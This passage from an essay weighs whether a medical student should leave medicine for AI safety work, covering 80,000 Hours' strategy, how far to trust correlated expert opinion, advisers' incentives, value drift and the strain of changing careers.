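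80,000 Hours has not set a public trigger of this kind in its current strategy, such as a date, benchmark or level of investment that would prompt a review. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (2026) describes the organisation as "cause-neutral" and says its activities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. Its focus on AI has meanwhile become firmer. The strategy covers misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and biological risks that AI makes worse, which 80,000 Hours considers the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". By May 2026 it had 50 staff and was hiring more.

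A public trigger would help outsiders tell whether the organisation was keeping its promise to follow the evidence. But slow AI progress is an imperfect test, because it might give safety researchers more time to do useful work, so AI could remain the top priority for a student with a long career ahead. It would be safer for the organisation to promise a full public review if progress misses a stated target than to promise to reverse its strategy automatically.

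### How far a student should defer

A medical student can't check every argument about AI herself, so she has to rely on other people to some extent. When fifty thoughtful people at a conference tell her that AI matters most, it is natural to count this as fifty pieces of evidence. It is fifty only if they reached their views independently. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* people's estimates is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

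number of independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.2, fifty people are worth fewer than five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and even a thousand wouldn't be worth more than that.

Effective altruists' views on AI are probably quite strongly correlated, because many of them read the same few authors, talk to one another and joined partly because they found the arguments convincing. One member, JWS, wrote in *JWS's Quick takes* after the movement's 2024 London conference that the case for AI's overwhelming importance had received too little argument and scrutiny, though this is one person's impression.

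Outsiders have their own shared habits of thought. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off the AI safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Suspicion of recruiters is healthy, but it isn't an argument about AI. A student would learn more from one sceptic who has studied the arguments closely, such as David Thorstad, than from many who have dismissed them without studying them.

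Copying a trusted group's forecast is no safer than copying its ranking of problems. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its public estimate to a later date, and that November the AI Futures Project changed its own to a much earlier one. A student who adopted each new forecast would have worried less about her degree in the spring, then much more by winter.

Advisers also have an interest in the outcome. 80,000 Hours pursues its strategy in two ways, one of which is helping people into jobs that make advanced AI go well, so its staff will naturally see a successful move into AI as a success for the organisation. It aims its website mostly at the younger part of an audience aged 18 to 45, and one reason it gives is that younger people are more willing to change careers and do unusual things. That makes sense for an organisation that wants to have an effect, but it also means that many of its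 readers have had little chance to find out what they are good at. A student could ask any adviser what would have led them to recommend staying, and how many of the people they encouraged to leave have found useful work.

A student who is still in training also wants to believe that it is worthwhile, a bias the Berlin student admitted to. Once she has given up her place, she wants to believe that AI is as dangerous as she thought, because otherwise her choice will look foolish.

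Her values may also change, whichever path she takes. Effective altruists call this value drift, and the usual example is a student who settles into clinical work. But a student who leaves might take a job at an AI company to make its systems safer and gradually come to care more about the company's success. The head of 80,000 Hours' website worries about people who take jobs with "AI safety" in the name without asking whether the work helps. It also becomes harder for a student to admit that she has changed her mind about AI if her friends, employer and funder all belong to the same movement.

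She should therefore defer more on some questions than on others. People who hire for AI safety organisations know much better than she does what the jobs involve and how strong the other applicants are. Forecasters know more about the pace of AI, though their estimates differ by decades. Nobody in the movement knows better than she does how much her parents depend on her income, or how she would cope with two years of rejections.

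### The strain of staying and of leaving

Habryka also cited doctors' wellbeing as a reason to leave medicine, writing that their rates of depression and suicide are far above the population average. He gave no figures. Even if he is right, a student needs to know how she would feel if she left medicine, and she can't learn that from the population average.

Trying to get into AI safety can be miserable too. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus, who had worked in software engineering and cybersecurity, describes taking brief temporary work for an underfunded organisation and sometimes reaching the final interview at a large AI company. These near misses made it harder to stop trying, because important work always seemed close. Prometheus couldn't tell whether persisting was sensible or would lead to permanent unemployment, and feared that AI would take over the old jobs before Prometheus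 could return to them.

One account can't show how common this is, and a survey could easily mislead. A survey of people who work in AI safety would miss everyone who gave up, and a survey of doctors would include many who never wanted to do anything else. It would be more useful to compare medical students who tried to leave, including those who were unsuccessful, with similar students who considered leaving but stayed.

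Prometheus's account suggests one way for people who encourage a student to switch to reduce the harm if they turn out to be wrong. They can help her decide, before she starts, how many months and how much of her savings to spend trying, and make it clear that they will think no less of her if she goes back to medicine.
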